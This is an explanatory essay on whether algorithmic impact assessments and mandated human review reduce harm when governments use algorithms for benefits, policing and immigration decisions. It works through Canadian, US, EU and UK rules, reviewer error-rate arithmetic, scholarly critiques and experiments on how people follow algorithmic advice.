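# Do algorithmic impact assessments and mandated human review reduce harm in government AI use?

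## What the safeguards require and how harm could be measured

Government agencies use algorithms to help decide who receives a benefit, which visa applicants face closer questioning, where police patrol and which reports of child neglect lead to a home visit. Some are statistical models built from past cases, and others are sets of rules that officials wrote. When a system makes a mistake, the person affected may lose income, liberty or a place to live.

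Governments rely mainly on two safeguards against harm from automated systems. An *algorithmic impact assessment* is a structured written examination of how a system may affect people, which officials must complete before or during its use. *Human review* means that a person examines the system's output in an individual case and can change the result. The official rules deal almost entirely with whether agencies carry out these safeguards, rather than whether the safeguards reduce harm.

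### A benefits claim from application to appeal

An invented case shows where each safeguard applies. A national benefits agency plans to buy a system that estimates the probability that a housing benefit claim contains false information. Early in the project, a team of officials fills in an impact assessment describing the data (tax records, past claims and past fraud investigations), the decisions the score will inform and the people it could hurt. One official points out that workers on irregular shifts declare a different income every month, which could raise their scores even when they are honest. The developer tests for this problem and changes one input, and a senior official signs the assessment.

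A year later a warehouse worker on irregular shifts applies. The system gives the claim a high risk score anyway, and a caseworker opens the file. The caseworker can pay the claim, refuse it or ask for payslips, and with forty files to close that day, refuses it. The claimant appeals. Nine weeks later a second official reads the payslips, finds nothing wrong and orders payment, but by then the claimant is two months behind with the rent.

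The agency followed all of its procedures, but the claimant was still wrongly denied and faced a long delay. The case also involved human review at two points. The caseworker reviews every high-scoring claim before any decision takes effect, while the appeal official reviews only the refusals that people contest, after the money has failed to arrive.

### Counting a reviewer's errors

An *override* is a reviewer's decision to depart from the system's output. Overrides can be right or wrong, so judging them requires two rates. The *detection rate* is the share of the system's errors that the reviewer corrects, and the *false override rate* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes.

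If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false override rate, then the share of wrong decisions after review is *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. Review reduces the number of errors only if *de* is larger than *f*(1 − *e*). Suppose the system processes 1,000 claims and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer with a detection rate of 40% and a false override rate of 5% corrects 40 of those errors but adds 45 new ones among the 900 correct outputs, so the total rises from 100 to 105. When 10% of outputs are wrong, the detection rate has to be more than nine times the false override rate for review to reduce the number of errors. This calculation counts all errors equally, but some do more harm than others. A reviewer who corrects 40 wrongful refusals and makes 45 mistaken payments has probably done more good than harm.

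Two tendencies can worsen these rates. *Automation bias* means accepting a system's output without enough checking, or missing problems it does not flag, and it lowers the detection rate. *Selective adherence* means following algorithmic advice when it matches one's own stereotypes and discounting it when it does not. A reviewer who does this may have acceptable rates overall but poor ones for a particular group of claimants. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, therefore warned in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a person to the process does not by itself ensure better outcomes. In its *Checklist on Human Intervention of ADM* (2026), the EDPS says the effectiveness of oversight depends on how it is designed and implemented in practice.

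### Canada: a questionnaire that sets the level of protection

Canada's federal rules are in the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019. It was issued by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative policy for federal departments. About 97 institutions fall under the directive, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, though the Canada Revenue Agency does not. The directive covers any system that assists or replaces an official's judgement about a client, including systems that run on hand-written rules and systems that only supply a score to an officer who makes the final decision. It would cover the fraud score in the invented claim, but not a program that applies a statutory age limit.

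Departments must complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publish the second version. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points and 41 mitigation questions worth up to 77. Questions about data and about impact on people account for nearly two thirds of the risk points. The score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system at one of four impact levels, and the level determines the safeguards. The table gives the requirements in the directive's 2023 text.

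| Impact level | Score | Who decides | Peer review | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little to none) | 0–25% | The system may decide alone | None | None |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | The system may decide alone | At least one expert | None |
| III (high) | 51–75% | A human makes the final decision | At least one expert | Deputy head of the department |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | A human makes the final decision | At least two experts | Treasury Board |

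Peer review here means that qualified experts, for instance from a university or another government body, examine the system before launch. The department then publishes the review or a plain-language summary.

Good answers about mitigation can remove the requirement that a person make the final decision. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points gets 15% off its raw risk score. Suppose the invented benefits system scores 90 risk points, or 53%, which puts it at Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and it drops to Level II, which does not have that requirement. Officials who do not know the answer to a question must also choose the lowest-scoring option, which lowers the measured risk.

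The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger testing, monitoring and senior-level accountability among the aims. A November 2024 consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept the division between Levels II and III. Under the draft, reviewers at the higher levels would check the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness, and could override them. Departments would also have to record overrides, client complaints and unexpected impacts, and use those records to correct problems. Calculating detection rates would require records of this kind.

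### The United States: minimum practices

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency management, sets rules for how US federal agencies use AI. Its memorandum *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, introduced *minimum practices*, the safeguards required for agencies' riskiest uses of AI, which it called "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting". Agencies without an extension or a waiver had until 1 December 2024 to apply these practices or stop using the systems.

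In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced that memorandum with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It merged the two categories into *high-impact AI*: AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Decisions on eligibility for critical federal benefits and the detection of benefit fraud both fall under this heading by presumption, and a system can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees it. There are seven minimum practices:

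1. testing before deployment, with a plan for reducing risks
2. an AI impact assessment before deployment, with periodic updates
3. ongoing monitoring for adverse effects
4. training and assessment of the staff who operate the system
5. human oversight, intervention and accountability suited to the use
6. timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate", for people affected
7. a way for users and the public to give feedback, where appropriate

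The impact assessment must cover the system's purpose and expected benefit compared with the agency's existing process, the quality of the data, and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer from the same agency who did not help develop the system must comment on the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. Agencies had a year to document this, and must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply.

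Agencies can avoid the practices in several ways. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a practice that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations, and an agency official can determine in writing that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. Agencies must publish summaries of these waivers and determinations, as far as law and government policy allow. They must also publish a yearly list of their AI uses, called a *use case inventory*, but the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt from this requirement.

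M-25-21 dropped some of the 2024 protections. M-24-10 required agencies to test rights-impacting systems for significant differences in performance across demographic groups, and to stop using any system whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks. M-25-21 does not separately require either, although agencies must still describe how they would mitigate unlawful discrimination. M-25-21's definition of AI excludes systems that run only on human-written rules, so a hand-coded fraud check could need an assessment under Canada's rules but not under the US memo.

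### The European Union: a right in force and two duties postponed

An older European rule on human involvement, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by EU or national law. Governments mostly rely on the last exception, which requires the authorising law to include suitable protections.

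Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, explained in 2019 that a system that only supports a human decision falls outside the article, but the human input has to be meaningful, so rubber-stamping an automated decision is not enough. The ICO's *Human review* guidance calls for reviewers with the knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge the output. The Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document on how to organise such involvement, distinguishes intervention before a decision from the intervention a person can demand afterwards. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies new guidance on the UK's 2025 changes to these rules, refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

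In the hypothetical claim, Article 22 would apply to the refusal if the caseworker just copied the score into a decision, but not if the caseworker actually considered the file. The agency's paperwork might look the same in both cases.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 brings in both safeguards for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in public benefits, policing and migration. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or stop them. Article 27 requires public bodies to complete an impact assessment before first using a system. The assessment must set out which groups the system is likely to affect, what harm it could do them, who will oversee it and what will happen if that harm occurs.

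Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, moved the starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amended *Article 113* delays Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Articles 14 and 27. The December 2027 date applies to stand-alone systems in the listed areas of use, including benefits and policing. AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* also lists 2 August 2030 as a new deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. The 2024 Act already set that date as the final deadline for systems in use before the high-risk duties began, and it probably still applies only to those systems. If so, a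 benefits algorithm that is already running could go without either safeguard under the Act until 2030. The postponement does not affect Article 22 of the GDPR.

### Four steps from paperwork to harm

Evidence about these safeguards comes in very different kinds, and a scale of four steps helps to keep them apart.

| Step | In the invented claim | Where evidence can come from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agency carried out the safeguard | Officials completed the assessment, and a caseworker opened the file | Published assessments, inventories, compliance reports |
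| 2. The safeguard changed the system | The developer altered one input | Design records, cancelled or redesigned projects |
| 3. The safeguard changed decisions | The appeal official reversed the refusal | Override logs, appeal records, experiments |
| 4. Fewer people suffered harm | Fewer eligible shift workers fell behind with the rent | Comparison with similar people whom the safeguard did not cover |

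*Process evidence* shows that an agency carried out a safeguard, which is step 1. *Outcome evidence* shows that fewer people were harmed, which is step 4. Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. The reviewer in the earlier calculation changed 85 decisions, which would look impressive in an override log, but left the agency with five more errors than before. Human review can also reach step 3 without step 2, since a caseworker can correct a decision without changing the system.

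The harms at step 4 differ by field. In benefits programs, the main ones are wrongful denial, when an eligible person gets nothing, and false accusation, when an agency treats an honest claimant as a fraudster and perhaps demands money back. In policing, courts and immigration, people can be wrongfully detained. Unequal error rates are a separate harm, because a system can make fewer mistakes in total while concentrating them on one group. Delay is also a harm, and human review can itself cause it because checking takes time.

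Agencies rarely count these harms with and without a safeguard, and none of the rules above requires them to. Canadian departments must publish information on how well a system meets the programme's objectives, and US agencies must compare the expected benefits of AI with their existing process. Both requirements concern the system's value and don't isolate the effect of the impact assessment or the human reviewer.

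Counting the harm a safeguard prevents would require a comparison group, and making the safeguard mandatory tends to remove that group. If every high-scoring claim goes to a caseworker, there are no similar unreviewed claims to compare. An agency could create a comparison by introducing review in some offices before others, or by randomly choosing which caseworkers see the score. Officials may be reluctant to do either when the rules present the safeguard as a protection owed to everyone.

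The true answer in each case is often unknown as well. A claimant who is wrongly refused and does not appeal looks the same in the agency's records as one who was rightly refused. Appeals reveal some errors, but people who appeal are likely to have more time, better advice or a stronger case than those who give up. In other cases, nobody can observe whether a person in detention would have absconded if released, or whether a refused visa applicant would have overstayed. Uneven scrutiny distorts the record further. Between 2015 and 2020 the UK Home Office sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers examined the higher levels more closely, according to *When Is a Decision Automated*. Officers who look harder at one nationality will tend to find more grounds for refusal among its applicants, even if applicants of every nationality are equally honest.

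Finally, agencies usually adopt the safeguard and the system together. If wrongful denials fall after the launch, the cause may be a more accurate model, the caseworker's review, a change to the form or a change in who applies. Comparing systems does not isolate the safeguard's effect either, because the riskiest systems get the strictest safeguards. A Level IV system with two peer reviewers may well harm more people than a Level I system with none, even if peer review reduces harm.

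## How the safeguards are supposed to work, and why critics expect them to fail

Because there are so few comparison groups to learn from, much of the argument over these safeguards is about how they are supposed to work. Human review prevents harm if the decisions reviewers change are mostly wrong ones, and an impact assessment prevents harm if officials find a defect early and fix it. Critics argue that agencies seldom meet either condition in practice.

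### Review gets harder to justify as systems improve

Human review reduces errors only if reviewers fix more errors than they introduce by overriding correct decisions. This requires *ed* > (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the system's error rate, *d* is the share of its errors that reviewers catch and fix, and *f* is the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly override.

Suppose an agency decides 10,000 claims with a system that is wrong 5% of the time, and staff review every decision. If the reviewers catch 40% of the 500 errors, they correct 200. If they also wrongly change 2% of the 9,500 correct decisions, they add 190 errors, for a net reduction of ten. At fifteen minutes a file, the review takes 2,500 hours. If they wrongly change 3% instead, they add 285 errors, and the agency ends up with 85 more errors than it would have had without review.

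| System's error rate | False override rate | Errors before review | Corrected | Created | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 500 | 200 | 190 | 490 |
| 5% | 3% | 500 | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| 1% | 2% | 100 | 40 | 198 | 258 |
| 1% | 0.4% | 100 | 40 | 40 | 100 |

When a system is more accurate, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs they could wrongly change. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, the false override rate has to stay below about 0.4%, or one wrong change in every 250 correct outputs, for review to reduce errors. The same reviewers who slightly improved the weaker system would more than double the errors of the better one. On accuracy alone, review therefore helps most when the system is poor, but that is also when an agency has the strongest reason not to use the system.

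The table simplifies by holding the detection rate at 40%. A more accurate system may leave only the hardest errors, and reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of those. They might also come to trust the system and change fewer of its outputs, right or wrong, which would lower both rates.

In other words, more than half of the reviewers' changes must be right. An agency could test this by re-examining a sample of overridden cases, without establishing the correct answer in every file.

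### Weighing a wrongful denial against a wrongful payment

Human review can reduce the number of errors while increasing harm, or the reverse, when some errors are more harmful than others. Suppose a wrongful payment does one unit of harm and a wrongful denial does three. A suspicious reviewer who corrects 200 wrongful payments but creates 190 wrongful denials reduces errors by ten, but removes 200 units of harm and adds 570. A lenient reviewer who corrects 200 wrongful denials but creates 285 wrongful payments adds 85 errors, yet reduces harm by 315 units.

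The factor of three is a judgment, and a finance ministry and a welfare charity would probably choose different numbers. The agency also needs separate detection and false override rates for payments and refusals, because a suspicious reviewer and a lenient one can have the same overall rates.

Weighting errors by harm also changes how the two kinds of review compare. An official who hears appeals against refusals sees only people who have already been refused, so the typical mistake is to pay someone who should not have been paid or to leave a wrongful refusal in place. Appeals therefore carry little risk of creating new wrongful refusals, which are the more harmful error, but they help only the people who contest a refusal.

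### Four things an assessment has to get right

No similar formula exists for impact assessments, but the steps between the form and a prevented harm are easy to list:

1. Officials complete the assessment before deployment, while they can still change or drop the system.
2. The assessment identifies the defect that would hurt people.
3. Someone with the power to change, delay or cancel the project acts on it.
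4. The change works.

The assessment prevents a harm only if every step succeeds. If each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded, the assessment prevents only about 41% of the harms it could have prevented (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). In the invented housing benefit case, only the last step failed, because the developer's change was not enough to bring down the warehouse worker's score.

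An assessment can also help outside this chain, because an agency that expects to publish its answers may design a system more carefully or never propose it. This effect would be hard to detect, since the agency would have no defect to report on the form and no cancelled project in its files.

The second and third steps depend heavily on who fills in the form. In *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the legal scholar Andrew Selbst (2021) distinguishes two purposes of these assessments. The first is to make the people who build a system think about its effects early, when changes are easier to make. The second is to record what they decided and why, so that regulators and the public can use the record later. The assessments are modeled on US environmental law, which has required impact assessments since 1969. According to Selbst, they are most useful when only a project's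 builders can estimate its effects but have too little incentive to do so.

That same gap in knowledge is also the method's weakness, because regulators must rely on the builders to write the assessment, and the builders can write it in their own interest. A company that records a defect creates a document that could be used against it in court, and one that looks hard for defects may delay its product. Selbst therefore expects the first purpose to succeed only in organisations that feel a social obligation, not in those that merely want to comply. The second purpose is more robust, because outsiders can learn something even from incomplete records.

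Selbst was writing about private firms, which seek profit as government agencies do not. The argument still largely applies to agencies because, as Selbst notes, private developers build almost all AI systems, including those that governments use. Agencies also have their own reasons to go easy on a project. By the time officials open the questionnaire, a minister may have announced the system and the budget may depend on the savings. A framework for public agencies from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, tries to address this. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman and colleagues propose that agencies assess their own systems and also set up review by external researchers. Those researchers could strengthen the second step considerably, but the third still needs someone inside government who is willing to stop a project.

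### Ben Green's case against human oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) is the fullest critique of mandated human review. Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, collected 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend such oversight, and sorted them by the principle each one stressed. Twenty-three were laws or bills and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned risk scores used in US criminal justice and child protection, which Green chose because they were controversial, so the collection is not a representative sample.

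| Type of rule | Documents | Example | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricts decisions based "solely" on automation | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | A token human is enough to escape the rule |
| Stresses human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive | People tend to override in the wrong cases |
| Requires "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's facial recognition law | Nobody defines "meaningful", and its usual ingredients do not reliably help |

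Green's first criticism is that people cannot do the job these rules give them. In the experiments Green reviews, people mostly struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, even with explanations or training. Green argues that this is to be expected, because agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff do, then ask the same staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes. Judging someone else's prediction can also be harder than making one's own, particularly when the method is opaque.

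This reasoning is weaker where the reviewer has information that the system lacks. A caseworker who has read the payslips can correct a score that left them out, without being a better forecaster in general. Green acknowledges roughly this kind of exception, citing an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child protection staff overrode many of a risk tool's errors. Offices will differ in how often reviewers have such information and the time to use it. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, points out that agencies often introduce these systems to save time, and that time pressure and productivity targets push officials towards accepting the output.

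The second criticism is that oversight rules make bad systems acceptable. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in the score, but allowed judges to consult it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It then upheld the defendant's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score can't improve sentencing without changing some sentences, and courts have no reason to use it if it isn't allowed to change any. A judge's freedom to ignore the score also doesn't resolve the court's concerns about its quality and whether it belonged in sentencing at all.

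Green proposes a two-stage process called *institutional oversight*, rather than removing the human and letting the algorithm run alone. In the first stage, an agency would have to justify in writing that an algorithm suits the decision. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the algorithm should have a smaller role when the decision needs more individual judgement or the algorithm is less trustworthy. If the agency plans to rely on human review, it would have to show by experiment that review works, first with members of the public and then with the officials who will use the system. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

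Institutional oversight is in effect a much stricter impact assessment, so it depends on the same chain of steps described above. An elected council with a veto would help with the third step, where ordinary assessments look weakest. But the agency that wants the system would still write the justification, which is the problem Selbst describes. The more distinctive part of the plan is testing reviewers before launch. Green found no policy that required this, although such tests would measure how often reviewers catch the system's errors and how often they override correct outputs, and the case for review depends on those rates.

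### When the reviewer takes the blame

Green also argues that oversight rules move responsibility from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it. The idea draws on *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), which compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who protects a technology by taking the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it.

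One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the gauge the operators relied on was misleading. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged equipment that started the accident. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

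Green sees the same pattern in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the chief disciplined a detective and a commanding officer, even though the chief had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have done far more checking, but they had not chosen to buy the software, and human review could not have justified buying a tool with that error rate.

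These individual cases can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly. Government offices also differ from power plants because the public authority usually remains legally responsible for the decision, so a claimant who challenges a refusal challenges the agency, not the caseworker. In benefits work, then, a caseworker in the crumple zone is likely to face discipline and bad publicity rather than legal liability. Fear of those consequences could still distort reviews by giving caseworkers a good reason not to override a score that might later prove right.

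### How adding a person can remove legal protection

Some laws give people extra rights when a machine decides about them, and withdraw those rights when a human takes part. The UK's current version is in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), which replaced Article 22 of the UK's GDPR with four new articles, fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22C, an organisation that takes a significant decision by automated means must:

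- give the person information about the decision
- let the person make representations
- provide human intervention on request
- let the person contest the outcome

These four safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. Ordinary appeal rights and general data protection duties apply either way.

Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO's view that the 2025 Act changed the law "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The ICO published a draft interpretation of the new articles, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), in March 2026. In November it still described its guidance as forthcoming.

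In the housing benefit claim, the claimant therefore loses all four rights if a caseworker gives the file some real thought, even if the score largely settled the matter. The agency decides, at least initially, whether the caseworker's involvement was meaningful. Because the right to information depends on that judgment, a claimant may never be told about the score, and would then struggle to dispute the agency's judgment.

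When rights cover only fully automated decisions, agencies have a reason to add a human reviewer other than catching errors. *Humans in the Loop*, from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), which works with the capital's local councils, describes both motives. In theory, the reviewing officer guards against AI error and also keeps the system from counting as fully automated. The rights then no longer apply, even though adding an officer introduces one of the main dangers, automation bias. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) explains that this bias matters most in administration when an official works alongside an automated process. The US test, whether an output is a "principal basis" for a decision, avoids this particular problem because it applies with or without a human.

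Some guidance uses how often reviewers disagree with the system to judge whether their involvement is meaningful. According to Green, European and UK regulators have warned that decisions may count as solely automated if staff agree with the output too routinely. This is a poor test because a perfect reviewer of a system that is right 99% of the time would agree with it 99% of the time, and a quota of disagreements would only make reviewers override more correct outputs.

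The EU's highest court, the CJEU, has instead looked at how much a score influences the decision. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, concerned a German woman whose loan application failed after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA would not reveal how it weighted her data, and argued that its clients made the lending decisions. The German court hearing her case had found that a low score led banks to refuse in almost all cases. The CJEU held that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22. Such scoring is prohibited unless one of the exceptions applies.

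The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the score worked. By the same logic, a government could not avoid Article 22 by having an official issue refusals that simply follow the score. The ruling may not extend to many government systems, however, because the court's reasoning about the gap referred to situations with three parties, and in many of these systems the same agency calculates the score and makes the decision. The 2023 EU judgment also does not bind UK courts, though the 2025 Act takes a similar approach by requiring anyone who assesses human involvement to consider how far profiling produced the decision.

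The EDPS suggests a practical equivalent for agencies that are not ready to treat advice as a decision in law. If staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the agency should presume that the process is automated and design its oversight accordingly.

British public law may offer another route. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, turns to the duty to take reasonable steps to get the information a decision requires. The courts applied it in a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The education secretary had ordered the council to go ahead with comprehensive schools, believing that it could not select grammar school pupils in time because teachers were refusing to help. The courts found the order unlawful because the minister had not established whether the council could manage without the teachers.

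Huq argues that an official who relies on an AI recommendation has a similar duty to inquire into the system, including whether it is reliable and suited to the task. The duty would fall on the public authority and would cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, which Article 22C leaves out. A review by an official who knew nothing about the system's error rate would also be harder to defend.

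Courts leave it to the authority to decide how much to inquire, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, doubts that this standard is demanding enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because a system's reliability becomes central to a rational decision once an authority relies heavily on it. Under either approach, a claimant would have to go to court after the harm had happened, which few people refused housing benefit can do.

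### What accuracy does not measure

Defenders of human review can accept most of the arithmetic and still object that it leaves out much of what review is for. The formula assumes that every case has a correct answer, which is true of some questions, such as whether a claimant's income was below a limit. But benefit rules may also allow payment in cases of "exceptional hardship", and officials have to decide what that means for a particular family. When a caseworker overrides the score on such a question, it may be impossible to say whether that was an error or a proper use of discretion.

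Green sets out much of the case for human review before criticising the policies built on it. Judges, social workers and benefits officers apply policies with conflicting aims to people whose circumstances no rule covers. An algorithm applies the rules it was given even when a case is unlike anything in its data. Many people also find it dehumanising to be judged by an algorithm, and regard its decisions as less fair. A person who can listen, explain and reconsider may therefore be worth having even if the number of errors stays the same. Appeals also require someone who can hear the argument and change the result.

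Most of these benefits depend on conditions similar to those the critics demand. A reviewer who does not understand a score can't explain it to the person it affected, as the SCHUFA case illustrates. A right to be heard does little for a claimant who does not know that an automated system was involved. Some of the benefits do not require a human to check every file. A legislature could give everyone the four rights in Article 22C, however much of the decision was automated, so that an agency could not avoid them by adding a token reviewer.

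Green argues that some tools, such as police facial recognition, would remain unjust even if reviewers caught every error, and that better review would only make these tools harder to oppose.

Green also argues that oversight policies lack a clear measure of success, because they require both consistent rules and individual discretion but don't set out how to trade one against the other. Defenders who base their case on dignity and fair process could respond by proposing their own measures, such as how many claimants had a chance to speak before a refusal took effect, how long they waited for a reviewer, and whether the reasons they received matched the file. A caseworker who must close forty files in a day would probably do badly on those measures too.

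## Laboratory experiments on people who check algorithmic advice

Agencies seldom know how many of a system's errors their reviewers catch. Experimenters can measure this because they choose the cases, know the right answers and decide when the advice will be wrong. They can also give advice to one group and not to another, a comparison agencies usually can't make when review is mandatory. But participants mostly judge invented cases on a screen, with little at stake beyond a small payment.

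### Officials, police officers and bankers

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias and selective adherence in the Netherlands. In their first experiment, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. A second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This selective adherence was about as strong with human advice as with algorithmic advice.

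Those participants were members of the public. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, they found neither bias. They suggest that the civil servants were wary because a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits had just broken. The design also measures automation bias only by comparison with a human expert's advice, so officials who accept too much bad advice from both sources would show none.

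In another Dutch experiment, police officers worked with a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) report in *‘Just like I thought’* that the officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and that explanations of the advice did not change their trust in it. Officers like these may well overrule a faulty system, but they would also overrule a fair one whenever it contradicted their prejudices.

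The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether reviewers prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. None took part as a government official, but the EU's oversight rules also rest on the hope that reviewers will prevent discrimination.

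The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for work and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality, and gave higher grades to men and, to a lesser extent, to Germans, while a "fair" model left out both traits. Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with advice from the fair model, the generic model or neither, and earned more if a chosen applicant had performed well.

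The professionals followed the two models about equally, even though the researchers had warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Without advice, the professionals tended to favour women. That preference disappeared when they used the fair model, but when they used the generic model they discriminated against women and Italian applicants. Their stated preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices just as much with a model as without one.

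Participants did not follow either model closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always taking the advice, but those with a model earned no more than those without one.

EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy innovation team, concluded from these results that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim, but its support for the second depends on the comparison. The generic model's advice made people's decisions worse for women than they would have been without it. The researchers did not compare those decisions with the model's own choices, but the professionals departed from its advice so often that their decisions probably discriminated less than the model's.

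### When a person improves on the system

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers a much wider set of experiments, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together, so the combination can be compared with the AI alone. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as in most government review.

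The researchers reported results as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). This second gap was slightly larger when participants chose from a fixed set of options, as a caseworker does when paying or refusing a claim (*g* = −0.27).

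When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse than leaving the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one experiment, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was four percentage points below the AI alone. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was seventeen points above the AI alone.

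One possible reason is that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgment. If so, this strengthens Green's objection to making staff check algorithms that outperform them. But the pattern is an average over very different experiments, whose results varied enormously. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human supervision of AI, also notes that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023.

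### Checking what a language model writes

Most of the systems in that meta-analysis predate the wide use of large language models, which can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer. Three experiments from 2026 measured how often people followed advice from these models when it was right and resisted it when it was wrong.

| Task and form of advice | Followed right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
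|---|---|---|
| Law school admission questions, with the model's explanation | 89% | 48% |
| Questions on which the model had low confidence | 77% | 39% |
| Medical questions, answer without a supporting citation | 34% | 92% |
| Medical questions, answer with a supporting citation | 77% | 35% |

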